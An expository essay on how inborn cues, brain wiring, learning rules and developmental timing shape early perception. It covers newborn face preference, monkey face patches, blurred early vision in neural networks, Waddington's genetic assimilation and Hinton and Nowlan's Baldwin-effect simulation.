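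Newborns may prefer faces simply because they can see them well, since they see only coarse, high-contrast detail and faces have plenty of it. Kleiner tested this in 1987 by splitting pictures into stripes of different widths. A picture's amplitudes are the strengths of each set of stripes, and its phases are their positions. If only visibility mattered, a picture with a face's amplitudes and a lattice's phases should attract newborns as much as a real face pattern. When the two appeared together, newborns looked at the face 69 per cent of the time. But in other comparisons the amplitudes did predict what they preferred, and Kleiner favoured the visibility account. Morton and Johnson also found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision attracted babies much more strongly than a face did, so Conspec is at most one influence among several.

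Their evidence for the three blobs is weaker than their evidence for a face bias. In one experiment, 41 newborns followed a drawn face farther than three squares arranged upside down, but they didn't reliably follow the squares farther when these were the right way up. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion reported that newborns prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, whether or not they resemble a face. This hardly matters if the bias serves to direct learning, since few top-heavy things other than faces appear close to a newborn, but a preference for top-heavy patterns is much less than knowledge of faces.

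The staff in the 1975 study wore partial masks, which limited what the babies could learn about faces in their first minutes. Morton and Johnson also checked whether the preference grew with age, and it did not. Its correlation with age was −0.20 among the 41 babies, who were no more than about two hours old, and −0.50 among 20 others on their second day. But some learning does begin very early. In a 1989 study, babies less than two days old, on average, looked at their mother for 60 per cent of the time when she sat beside a stranger. The researchers had controlled for smell, and Morton and Johnson suspect that the babies recognised the outline of her face or her hair.

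The most direct test of whether a preference for faces is inborn is to raise monkeys without letting them see faces, but the results conflict. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that such monkeys preferred pictures of faces from the start. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found no such preference. Both studies support a role for learning. Sugita's monkeys became good at telling apart only the kind of face, human or monkey, that they saw during their first month of seeing faces, and the monkeys in the 2017 study failed to develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. An inborn preference for faces is less certain in monkeys than in chicks.

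### Motion that looks alive

If someone films a walking hen in the dark with a few small lights on its body, an adult quickly sees from the dots' motion that they belong to an animal. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed films of this kind to chicks that had hatched in darkness. The chicks approached the walking pattern more than dots that moved in other ways, and a walking cat attracted them as much as a hen. Simion, Regolin and Hermann Bulf reported in 2008 that two-day-old babies looked longer at a dot-pattern hen than at randomly moving dots, and preferred an upright hen to an upside-down one.

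The babies had presumably never seen a hen, so they can't have learned its walk. The bias must respond to something that many walking animals share. It is too general for a chick to tell from it which animals are safe, but the nearest walking animal is usually its mother.

An even simpler cue is that animals start moving by themselves. Elena Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara showed chicks one object that started moving on its own and another that moved only when something hit it, and the chicks preferred the first. Elisa Di Giorgio and colleagues reported in 2017 that newborn babies also look longer at an object that starts moving by itself, and that this preference disappears when they can't see it start.

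### Learning to find hands

Morton and Johnson also considered whether Conspec might send Conlern a "learn now" signal whenever a face was in view, but they had no evidence for this in babies. A 2012 computer model in Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* showed how much a learner could gain from such a signal. The model had to find human hands in video with no labels showing where the hands were.

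Hands matter to an infant because they show what people are trying to do, but they are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out. General methods of the time were very bad at finding them. Only 0.5 per cent of the 2,500 most eye-catching patches of the video contained a hand, and the figure was 0.2 per cent for a program that looked for objects of any kind.

So Ullman and colleagues built in one crude bias, a detector for what they call "mover" events, in which something moving makes a stationary thing move or change on contact. The program worked as follows:

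1. Divide each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels.
2. Flag a cell if it has been still for two seconds, motion then flows in and out of it, and it is still again for two seconds but looks different.
3. Cut out a larger patch around each flagged cell as a presumed hand, and follow it for two seconds to collect more views.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on 2,500 of these patches and 2,500 patches from the surroundings.
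5. Use the classifier's most confident detections to train two new classifiers, one that recognises a hand by its appearance and one that recognises it by its position relative to the face and arms. Combine them and repeat.

The detector is set off when a hand picks up a cup, because the spot where the cup stood looks different afterwards, but not when a hand waves in front of the cup.

About 65 per cent of the flagged patches contained hands. After step 4, 97 per cent of the classifier's detections were correct, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands. The repetitions in step 5 helped it find more, because a hand in an unfamiliar shape was still at the end of an arm, where the position classifier could find it and supply new examples of appearance. After three rounds, the program did nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had marked. The training and test videos together lasted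 about 65 minutes.

It may seem strange that a classifier with a third of its labels wrong could be 97 per cent correct. Let H be how common a certain kind of patch is among hands, and B how common it is in the background. If the wrong labels fall on random bits of background, the patch is more common among flagged patches than in the background by a factor of

0.65 × (H / B) + 0.35

The factor rises with H / B, so the most hand-like patches still get the highest scores. Mistakes do more harm when they resemble one another, which may be why motion alone was a poor cue. Only 17 per cent of the fastest-moving patches contained hands, and many of the others were presumably arms and legs. A classifier trained on these fast-moving patches was right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent at the same point for one trained on mover events.

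The program then used the same events to learn to estimate where people are looking, because people tend to look at a thing as they reach for it. At each mover event, the program stored a picture of the person's face along with the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions. On 807 images of people it had not seen in training, it came close to the accuracy of two human judges.

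Current systems, trained on enormous numbers of images, find hands and estimate gaze far better than this model. It still matters as an account of learning from little data, but besides mover events it relied on a ready-made face detector, an ability to follow moving things and an inborn link between hands and faces. The camera also stayed still, whereas a baby's eyes and head keep moving. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with mover detection or learn it early. They also make a testable prediction that infants who often see a machine move things should come to expect the same things of it as they do of a hand.

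### A brain that trains itself

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies the same idea to the whole brain in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its connections start out random, so early in life its output is useless. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. It produces some behaviour directly and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other signals that determine what it learns. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's learn different things largely because different steering circuits train them.

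Byrnes uses mice to explain why each subsystem has its own senses. A dark shape that expands overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice run from it without learning to. The visual cortex might also learn to detect such shapes, but the genome can't connect that detector to the running circuit, because nobody can predict which cortical cells will do the detecting. So the superior colliculus has its own detector. Byrnes thinks a similar mechanism directs newborns' attention to faces, and cites Morton and Johnson.

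This leaves a puzzle. Adults feel fear, pride and shame about things that no brainstem circuit can detect, such as exam results. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's answer, which is that some circuits in the Learning Subsystem, called Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. A standard rule for learning of this kind, known as the delta rule, is

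Δw = η × (s − p) × c

Here c is the activity of a cortical cell, w is the strength of its connection to the assessor, s is the inborn signal, p is the assessor's prediction of that signal, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a wasp stings a child each time they meet. The cells that represent wasps are active just before the pain, so their connections to the assessor strengthen. If η is 0.2 and only those cells are active, the prediction reaches 67 per cent of the signal after five stings and 89 per cent after ten. The child then reacts to the sight of a wasp, and the genome did not have to specify which cells would represent wasps.

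Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. However, those regions also run many separate bodily functions, which might require many cell types anyway. Songbirds provide more specific support. In young birds, certain dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from its tutor, so the brain does generate a teaching signal from something learned. Asterisk acknowledges that much of Byrnes's theory, including how particular social instincts work, has yet to be worked out.

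The most disputed part is the idea that the cortex starts out random. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his supporters and Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among his probable opponents. He also rejects the idea that evolution "pretrains" the cortex as engineers pretrain a network. The compressed artificial genomes described earlier show that inheriting a partly trained network is possible in principle, but they don't show that the cortex is inherited that way.

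### What genes can and cannot point to

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, turned the problem of the unpredictable cells into a general argument:

1. Genes can wire a circuit to respond to something only if the signal for that thing appears at a place in the brain that they can predict.
2. People learn abstract concepts such as death, probably in a cortex that starts out random.
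3. A concept learned in this way doesn't form at a predictable place.
4. So genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes them afraid.

Signals from the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Anything more abstract would have to come from simple cues like this one and from how the learning systems are set up.

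To support the third step, Turner pointed out that brain areas take on very different functions in people blind from birth, who still care about others. This evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that when people blind from birth felt models of faces, roughly the same part of the cortex was active as when sighted people see faces. The region might therefore be predictable from genes, though the individual cells surely are not.

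Critics have disputed other steps in Turner's argument. One replied that genes could identify a concept by its properties instead of its location, using a circuit that strengthens its connections to whichever cells respond most to a few inherited examples. Another argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals that older circuits control, so its concepts are tied to fear or hunger from the start. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas. Byrnes's Thought Assessors learn a similar link, which is compatible with Turner's conclusion because the genes specify only the signal and the learning rule.

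*The heritability of human values* (2022) uses behaviour genetics to object that people's values are partly heritable. But differences in mathematical skill are heritable too, and Turner doubts that evolution wired in mathematics. Genes could influence values and mathematical skill by changing how well, or how fast, certain brain areas learn. A commenter on the same critique guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe an adult's learned desires.

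Turner has since become less confident in this argument. The original post gave about a 4 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought, which later edits changed to 8 and then 3 per cent. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30 per cent because of a method called gradient routing. This method makes chosen training examples change only chosen parts of an artificial network, so that what the network learns from them ends up in a known place. Nobody has shown that genes do anything similar, but the method weakens the third step of the argument.

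The argument is also weak against Spelke's view that a few abstract ideas, such as that of a solid body, are not learned and may depend on subcortical circuits. The second step doesn't apply to subcortical circuits, and genes could connect them to other circuits as easily as they connect the eye.

### Which core systems could start from a cue

If core knowledge is learned with the help of inborn cues, each system needs a cue simple enough for a small circuit to detect.

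| System | Possible cue | What the cue leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Something starts moving by itself, or moves something else | Goals, and the expectation that agents don't waste effort |
| Social beings | A face, a voice, eyes that meet the baby's | Who is attached to whom |
| Objects | Edges that move together | Solidity, and persistence out of sight |
| Places | The flow of the scene as the animal moves | The use of distance and direction to find a place |
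| Forms | Perhaps the reward from food of a certain shape | What other shapes are for |
| Number | None obvious | Number itself |

The agent system is the best case for an inborn teaching signal. Three-month-olds expected a person to reach efficiently only if the object changed when the hand touched it. A hand changing an object on contact is very nearly a mover event, so a mover detector could help an infant pick out the movements worth learning from. The infant would still have to learn from examples that hands usually take the shortest path, or inherit that expectation separately.

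Infants can also pick out social beings by simple cues. In 2002 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns look longer at faces that look directly at them. Johnson and colleagues think a crude face detector could account for this, because a direct gaze puts dark spots where the detector responds to them. That would weaken the case for an inborn understanding of eye contact, but babies would still get plenty of practice with people who are attending to them.

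Solidity is much harder to teach with an inborn signal. Solid things never pass through one another, so there is no event that a circuit could detect as a sign of solidity. A circuit that fired when one thing did pass through another would need to represent solid bodies and where they should stop, which is the knowledge it was supposed to teach. An infant could instead learn by predicting what it will see next and using its errors as the teaching signal. A bias toward looking at moving things would help by supplying good examples.

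A bias toward moving things wouldn't explain expectations about hidden objects, at least in chicks. The Woods' chicks kept their expectation about hidden objects despite thousands of misleading examples.

Number poses the same difficulty as solidity. Four dots can be large or small, close together or far apart, so no single visual feature marks a group of four, and a circuit that could label groups by number would already have to estimate number. Newborns also have some sense of number already, so there is very little time for teaching. A simpler possibility is that number needs no teaching. If one circuit already marks the position of each thing in view, a second circuit that adds up the marks would give a rough number, and genes would have to specify only how the two connect.

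## Wiring, learning rules and timing as inherited constraints

A rough sense of number could come from inherited wiring alone. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues built a general account of development on inheritance of this kind. (One of the five was Mark Johnson, who had proposed Conspec with John Morton.) In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) they distinguished three things that a genome could pass on:

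- Representations: the strengths of particular connections, set so that a newborn's circuit already encodes some piece of knowledge, such as that objects are solid.
- Architecture: the types of cell, the rule by which they learn, how densely they pack and which areas connect to which.
- Timing: when cells divide, when connections form and disappear, and when each sense begins to work.

Elman and colleagues doubted that genes specify representations in the cortex, because the genome is too small to list them and areas of cortex can take on different functions. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved visual cortex from fetal rats into the touch area of newborn rats, where it grew the clusters of cells, one per whisker, that normally form there. Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the relay station for hearing, and cells in the auditory cortex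 came to respond to light.

So genes don't fix the job of each piece of cortex in detail, but they may still fix much of the cortex's layout. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, point out that auditory cortex handles redirected visual signals according to its own organisation. The experiments also don't rule out inherited representations beneath the cortex, where Johnson placed Conspec.

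### Maps in newborn monkeys

Much of the visual cortex consists of retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the view. One part of each map represents the centre of gaze and another part the edges.

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, looked for these maps in two macaques, 10 and 18 days old. Pictures hardly produced a response in most of the cortex at that age, so the usual mapping method was impossible. Instead they recorded activity at rest and looked for places whose activity rose and fell together, a sign that those places are connected. They divided the primary visual cortex into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees, and found the band whose activity best matched that of each spot elsewhere.

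When the monkeys were over a year and a half old, ordinary mapping gave positions that differed from the newborn estimates by 2.2 degrees on average. The resting method was still off by 1.4 degrees when the monkeys were about three, so some of the error in the newborn estimates came from the method.

The study had only two monkeys, and both had been seeing for more than a week. But their cortex barely responded to pictures, so this experience is unlikely to have built the maps. In their later review, Arcaro and Livingstone add that people born blind also have such maps. They suggest that chemical gradients lay out the first sensory areas, that spontaneous activity refines them, and that each area then projects a mirror image of its map onto the cortex next to it. If this step repeats until maps cover the cortex, a genome needs very little information to specify dozens of them.

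### Raised by people in masks

Adult macaques have several face patches, which are areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The patches are in roughly the same places in every animal, and scans don't detect them until about 200 days after birth.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Four other macaques grew up normally and developed four or five face patches each. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none, but their maps of the visual field were normal, and they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places.

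In 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

Arcaro and colleagues propose that a map of the visual field and a habit of looking are enough to put a specialised region in the same place in every brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faces fill 5 per cent of a young monkey's view but that it looks straight at one in 30 per cent of its glances. Cells that represent the centre of gaze then receive a face in 30 per cent of glances, and cells that represent the edges in about 5 per cent. Hebb's rule with decay would then make the connections that respond to faces about six times as strong at the centre of the map as at its edges. The centre lies in the same place in every brain and nearly every infant monkey looks at faces, so no gene has to specify a face region.

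The maps may favour faces in another way. Cells near the centre of a map tend to prefer small, curved shapes, which suits them to faces, while cells near the edge tend to prefer large, straight ones, which suits them to scenes.

This account also explains regions that evolution can't have prepared. Arcaro and Livingstone's review describes regions for written words in people who can read, for symbols in young monkeys trained to tell them apart, and for Pokémon characters in people who played the game a lot as children. But hands mostly didn't take over the vacant face areas in the deprived monkeys, although the simplest version of the account predicts that they would. The extra hand responses appeared where hand patches normally lie.

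A nativist can answer that the face patches were there at birth and disappeared for lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such patches in a newborn, and that a theory compatible with their absence both at birth and after deprivation can hardly be tested. This reply is a little too strong, because scans could miss patches in a newborn's cortex if pictures barely activate it, and their own review mentions face-selective cells in macaques only five and a half weeks old.

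Their other conclusion, that monkeys learn to look at faces, is also open to doubt. The deprived monkeys first saw the test pictures at 90 days, and human babies stop following faces with their eyes after about 30 days. An inborn bias could have disappeared by then. *Face processing in animal models* describes rhesus monkeys that grew up without seeing faces and still seemed to have a coarse representation of them at three weeks. Arcaro and colleagues dispute an earlier report of this kind, by Sugita, because the deprived monkeys' preference for faces was not statistically reliable.

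Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, removed every picture containing a face from a neural network's training set. The network still developed units that preferred faces, though less selectively than usual. So a system can partly develop a face region through general visual learning without seeing any faces, although these monkeys made little progress toward one.

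### Prediction as an inherited goal

A map determines where learning happens but not what the learner tries to achieve. One candidate for an inherited goal is to predict the next input. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, whom Byrnes counts among his supporters, has worked this out in detail. O'Reilly, Wyatte and Rohrlich (2017), in *Deep Predictive Learning*, propose that the cortex makes and checks a prediction ten times a second:

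1. For about 75 milliseconds, the deep layers of the cortex send a prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, while the brain briefly shields them from the current input.
2. For the next 25 milliseconds, strong signals from the visual cortex replace the prediction with what the eyes actually saw.
3. The change spreads back through the cortex, and each synapse adjusts according to how the activity of its own two cells changed.

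A simple rule of this kind is

Δw = η × (x⁺ × y⁺ − x⁻ × y⁻)

where x⁻ and y⁻ are the activities of the two cells during the prediction, and x⁺ and y⁺ are their activities once the real input arrives. If the prediction was right, the terms cancel and nothing changes. The rule uses only information available at the synapse, yet O'Reilly and colleagues argue that it approximates backpropagation. That would satisfy the condition that learning be local.

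They tested the idea with a computer model that watched short movies. In each, one of 100 objects moved in some direction or stayed still, while the model's simulated eyes jumped to a new spot every 200 milliseconds. Without labels, the model learned to represent which object it was seeing regardless of where the object was.

Besides the prediction goal, the model needed separate pathways for where a thing is and what it is, a third to combine them, and direct connections from the highest areas to the lowest. It also had to learn about location first. Once it could predict where an object would be, most of the remaining error concerned what the object was, and the "what" pathway learned from that error. In the terms of *Rethinking Innateness*, an infant that learned as O'Reilly's model does would inherit a detailed architecture and a timetable, but no representations.

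O'Reilly and colleagues think learning of this kind could explain how so much knowledge appears in the first few months of life. A four-month-old has been awake for about a thousand hours, enough for about 36 million predictions at ten per second. Learning to predict also favors keeping track of hidden objects, because a learner that has forgotten the ball behind the sofa makes a large error when it rolls out.

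But each of the model's movies contained only one object, so nothing could hide anything else. A learner watching a ball disappear behind a sofa for two seconds would have to remember it through 20 rounds of prediction. The model shows that a system can learn to recognise objects through prediction, but testing whether a system can also learn this way that hidden objects still exist would take networks trained on much richer video.

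### Counting on a normal world

An inherited learning process works only if the environment provides the experience it needs. In 1987 the psychologist William Greenough and his colleagues distinguished two ways brains use experience. Experience-dependent plasticity stores information that differs between individuals, such as the layout of one's own street. Experience-expectant plasticity relies on things that every normal environment provides, such as edges, light in both eyes, and speech. In this second kind, the brain grows surplus synapses around the time the experience normally occurs, keeps those the experience activates, and removes many of the rest.

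Learning of this kind, unlike the belief that water is a liquid, would count as canalised even by Mameli and Bateson's stricter standard, because the timed surplus of synapses is a mechanism that makes it dependable. The gene-based part can also be quite general. In Halpern and Lotem's model, for example, an input at first counts as meaningful just by recurring often enough.

The drawback is that an abnormal environment can do lasting harm. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for the first few months. After they reopened the eye, most cells in the primary visual cortex responded only to the other eye, whereas similar closure in adult cats had little effect. A critical period is a stretch of early life when experience shapes a circuit far more than it can later. The macaques raised by people in masks may have missed one, because their face responses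 never became as strong as those of other monkeys, even after they had lived with other monkeys.

Children born with cataracts, which let no clear image through, offer the nearest human comparison. Maurer, in *Critical Periods Reexamined*, describes children whose cataracts surgeons removed between the first and ninth months. Those with cataracts in both eyes had normal acuity by their first birthday. But Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, review studies in which such patients, years later, can tell when a face's eyes or mouth have changed but often miss a change in the spacing between them.

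### Does it help to start with blurred vision?

The usual explanation is that these children missed a critical period for faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggest instead that they missed the blurry vision of early infancy. A newborn sees at 20 feet roughly what an adult sees at 400, and its vision sharpens over the first year. Surgery and contact lenses immediately give a child much sharper vision than a newborn's. If blur forces the brain to combine information over large areas, a child who skips it may rely too much on small details.

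Vogelsang and colleagues tested this on a network that learned to recognise faces. Blurring replaces each point of a picture with an average of its surroundings, in which a point at distance d has a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

so a larger σ means more blur. At σ = 4, a point four pixels away counts about 60 per cent as much as the point itself. The network saw blurred faces for the first half of training and sharp ones for the second. Its first-layer units came to cover larger areas, and according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), they stayed large after the pictures became sharp. Over a range of blur levels, this network recognised faces better than one that saw the same pictures in the opposite order, and much better than one that saw only sharp pictures.

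Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, reproduced the result but found that the blur-first network did better overall because the test included blurred faces. On sharp faces alone, the network trained only on sharp pictures did better. A network trained on a mix of sharp and blurred faces for all 500 passes through the training set beat them both. A network given 250 passes of blurred pictures before 500 mixed passes did worse than one given the mixed passes alone.

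Jang and Tong found that the benefit also depends on the task. They started training with a blur of σ = 8 and reduced it in steps to 0. Networks that learned faces this way could still recognise blurred faces at the end, but networks that learned 1,000 kinds of object lost the ability to recognise blurred images as they came to rely on fine detail. However, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) report in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that early blur helped a network learn everyday categories.

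Infants' vision is poor in other ways too, and these may matter more. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how human acuity, colour vision and sensitivity to faint contrast improve from birth to age 25. They then degraded a network's training pictures to match, with each pass through the pictures standing for two months of life. They tested the network on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture.

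| What improved during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clear pictures throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |
| Human adults, for comparison | 0.96 |

A version with stronger early limits reached 0.90, about the same as four-year-olds. A milder version reached 0.70 and also named objects slightly more accurately than the ordinary network (65 per cent against 63). Weak contrast seems to matter because a viewer who can't see faint differences loses most textures but keeps the main outlines.

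Lu and colleagues also shuffled the stages in time, so that a network was trained on the same mixture of good and bad vision without the progression. Its shape bias was clearly weaker. The order of the stages therefore affects how a network recognises things, even though Katzhendler and Weinshall found that it did not improve accuracy on faces.

Most of these networks learned from labelled pictures, which babies don't have. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained self-supervised networks on videos of objects, with the frames blurred and nearly grey early in training. Networks that began this way and then switched to ordinary training did better than standard ones at recognising objects and judging depth. But the researchers chose the length of the early stage (30 per cent of training) by searching for what worked best, so the result is better evidence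 for a useful training method than for a theory of infancy.

Brain scans provide limited human evidence. Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy on Developing Ventral Visual Stream*, compared the brain responses of 134 infants with those of networks trained on different amounts of blur. Two-month-olds resembled the networks trained on more blur more closely than nine-month-olds or adults did. That fits the idea that poor acuity shapes early vision, but it doesn't show that infants end up better off. The blur may be only a by-product of the time eyes take to grow.

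### What an animal can do the first time

In the earlier formula for how experience moves a setting in the brain, a good learning rule makes each step larger, and good wiring and timing make it more likely that experience points to the right value. At the first encounter, though, the number of experiences, n, is zero, so the animal has only its starting point. Inherited constraints on learning therefore predict abilities that improve gradually with experience, which fits the slow appearance of face patches. They don't obviously fit rats that avoid a drop the first time they see one, or newborns who see a jumping rod as a single object.

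The usual reply is that animals have already had some training by birth. Retinal waves can train circuits for edges and motion before the eyes see anything, which could explain the rats. A critical period that closed before hatching might explain why the Woods' chicks ignored thousands of objects that jumped while hidden. But the chicks would have had to learn about hidden objects before they hatched, and nobody has recorded activity in the embryo that could have taught them.

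Elman and colleagues' categories allow another answer, because architecture can do some jobs without learning. The circuit for rough number would be one example, and Medvid and colleagues' networks, which balanced a pole without practice, are another. Wiring this specific is hard to distinguish from a representation. The dispute is then about how much detail the genome specifies, and where in the brain. The location matters because a newborn's subcortical circuits could supply the first response while its cortex learns a more flexible one.

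Researchers could test whether chicks learn about objects before hatching by blocking spontaneous neural activity in the egg and then showing the chicks hidden objects. If the chicks still expected the objects to stay put, they could not have learned this from that activity. If they failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because abnormal development of the visual system could also cause the failure.

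## How evolution can make learned abilities inborn

Even if chicks learn nothing about hidden objects before they hatch, their distant ancestors may have had to learn about them after hatching. Over many generations, an ability that every member of a species once had to learn can come to develop with little or no learning, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

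In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) divide the process into two steps. First, animals that can learn something useful leave more offspring than animals that can't, so the ability to learn it spreads. Then, if what is useful stays the same for long enough, genetic variants that shorten the learning spread too, because animals that need less practice do better. Eventually, an animal may need no practice at all.

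Genetic assimilation is Waddington's term for a related process, in which a trait comes to appear without the environment that once triggered it. *The Baldwin Effect and Genetic Assimilation* (Crispo, 2007) defines both processes in terms of heritable changes that follow when the environment induces a new trait. Baldwin focused on how flexibility keeps animals alive in new conditions until selection has had time to act, and their descendants may stay just as flexible. Waddington focused on how a trait stops needing its trigger. Genetic assimilation doesn't require the trigger to involve learning or the trait to be useful.

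### Flies with a broken vein

*Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) describes heating fruit-fly pupae to 40 degrees Celsius for four hours. Some of the flies that emerged had a gap in a short vein that crosses the wing, or lacked the vein. Unheated flies from the same wild Edinburgh stock never had this defect.

In each generation he heated the pupae and bred only from flies with the defect. At the start, 34 per cent of the heated flies had it, and by the twentieth generation 98 per cent did. Some of the rise came from better timing, since from the fifth generation he heated pupae only at their most sensitive age. In a second line he bred only from heated flies with normal wings, and the defect fell to about 7 per cent by the sixteenth generation, though it later rose again for a while.

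Waddington also left some pupae from the first line unheated. They all grew normal wings until generation 14, when a few had the defect. By breeding from flies like these, he produced four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent of the flies had the defect at 25 degrees, with no heat shock.

Crosses between the lines showed that several genes contributed, and Waddington thought the original stock already contained the variants. A simple model with invented numbers shows how that could work. Suppose a vein breaks when a fly's weakness score reaches 10, each weakening variant adds 1, and the heat shock adds 4. No fly in the original stock has more than 9 variants, so all unheated flies look normal. The heat shock breaks the vein in flies with at least 6. Breeding from those flies brings more variants together, until some flies have 10 and their veins break without heat.

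Geneticists have since looked for the variants. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, used heat to produce extra wing veins in four inbred lines and in a mixed population bred from all four. In the mixed population, the extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation. Only one inbred line also kept them without heat. Another never did, and the other two died out under repeated heating. The genomes suggested that the variants responsible were present from the start. However, Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, describes a study by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues in which new mutations could also drive assimilation.

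Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins in flies that they never heated, and the trait spread in those flies too, so heat wasn't essential to it. Heat probably mattered more for Waddington's flies, because at first the unheated ones had no visible defect for him to select.

### A search with partial credit

Waddington's flies did not learn, and the broken vein did not benefit them. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a computer simulation centred on learning. Each simulated animal has 20 possible connections in its brain and one gene for each. A gene can specify that the connection is present, specify that it is absent, or leave it open. Only one setting of all 20 connections is useful, and the others are all equally useless. Any setting could be the useful one, and in this example it is the one with every connection present.

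The simulation works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 animals. On average, a quarter of their genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are open.
2. Let each animal guess. On each of up to 1,000 trials, it sets all its open connections at random. If it hits the right setting, it keeps it.
3. Choose parents at random, favouring animals with high fitness.
4. Make each child by copying one parent's genes up to a random point and the other parent's genes after it. A child inherits the open genes as open, without the settings its parents found.
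5. Repeat from step 2 with the children.

The fitness of an animal is

fitness = 1 + 19 × n / 1,000

where n is the number of trials it has left when it finds the right setting. An animal that never finds it has a fitness of 1, and an animal born with it has a fitness of 20.

Without open genes, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible animals, and only one of them has any advantage. An animal with 19 right genes does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor animals that are close. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

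Open genes give partial credit. An animal with even one wrong gene still can't succeed, but about three animals in the first thousand have no wrong genes. If such an animal has j open genes, each guess is right with probability p = 1/2ʲ, and the average number of trials left is

1,000 − (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰) / p

This gives the following averages for animals whose other genes are all right:

| Open genes | Chance that a guess is right | Average fitness |
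|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Learning replaces the single spike in fitness with a gradual rise that selection can follow. The table also shows why evolution stops before every gene is settled. Going from ten open genes to nine raises average fitness by 48 per cent, but settling the last open gene raises it by only 0.2 per cent. In the simulation, wrong genes disappeared while many open ones remained. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness after 50 generations was about 11.6, the same as that of an animal with nine open genes and no wrong ones. Without learning, it would have been about 1.

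The Baldwin effect therefore doesn't automatically make a learned ability fully inborn. If animals learn something quickly and early mistakes do them little harm, there is almost no selection pressure for the rest of it to become inborn.

Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, adapted the simulation to show that cooperation can also guide evolution by giving partial credit.

### How hard was the problem?

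Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They thought that even if a perfect animal appeared, mating would break up its genes before they could spread. Santos and colleagues showed that this is wrong.

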